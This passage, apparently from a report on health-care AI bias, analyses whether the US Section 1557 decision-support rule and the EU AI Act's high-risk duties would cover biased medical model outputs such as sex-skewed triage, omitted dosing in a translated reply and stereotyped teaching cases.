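The high-risk duties may not apply to a general chatbot if its maker does not intend it for medical use, even if doctors consult it every day. But a hospital that turns such a chatbot into a triage tool can become subject to the maker's duties.

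### Is stereotyped text covered?

Here is how the two laws would probably apply to four of the failures described earlier. These are readings of the texts, not court rulings:

| Failure | US rule on decision support tools | EU high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A triage model rates women with chest pain as less urgent than men | Covered, because sex is a listed trait | Covered from December 2027 |
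| A model recommends fewer scans for low-income patients | Not covered, unless the gap also follows a listed trait | Covered from August 2028 if the software is a high-risk medical device |
| A hospital chatbot leaves the maximum dose out of its Vietnamese reply | Uncertain, because a parent uses the answer and not a clinician, but the language-access duty applies | Covered only if the chatbot counts as high-risk |
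| A model makes nearly all its practice patients with sarcoidosis Black | Not covered | Not covered |

Stereotyped text that has no effect on care mostly falls outside both laws. HHS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the US rule applies to tools used in clinical decisions that affect the care people receive. The National Health Law Program notes in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many health care tools do not meet this definition.

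Section 1557's general ban is broader and covers programmes that educate health workers, so it could apply to a medical school that receives HHS money and teaches with skewed cases. But a complainant would still have to show that the cases excluded a person, denied them a benefit or otherwise discriminated against them, and a misleading picture of who gets a disease may not be enough.

A stigmatising note, such as the one that described a man as "non-compliant" because he missed a bus, is harder to classify. If another doctor reads it and gives him less pain relief, the note has affected his care. He would then have a stronger legal case, but he would have to link the decision to both the note and a protected trait such as race or disability.

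The EU Act contains no specific duty to avoid stereotypes. Human dignity is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that the maker of a high-risk system must also address biases that lead to demeaning text. That argument would not cover software that only writes teaching cases or routine letters, which is usually not high-risk. A hospital that wants to keep demeaning language out of its records can set its own standard and write it into the purchase contract.
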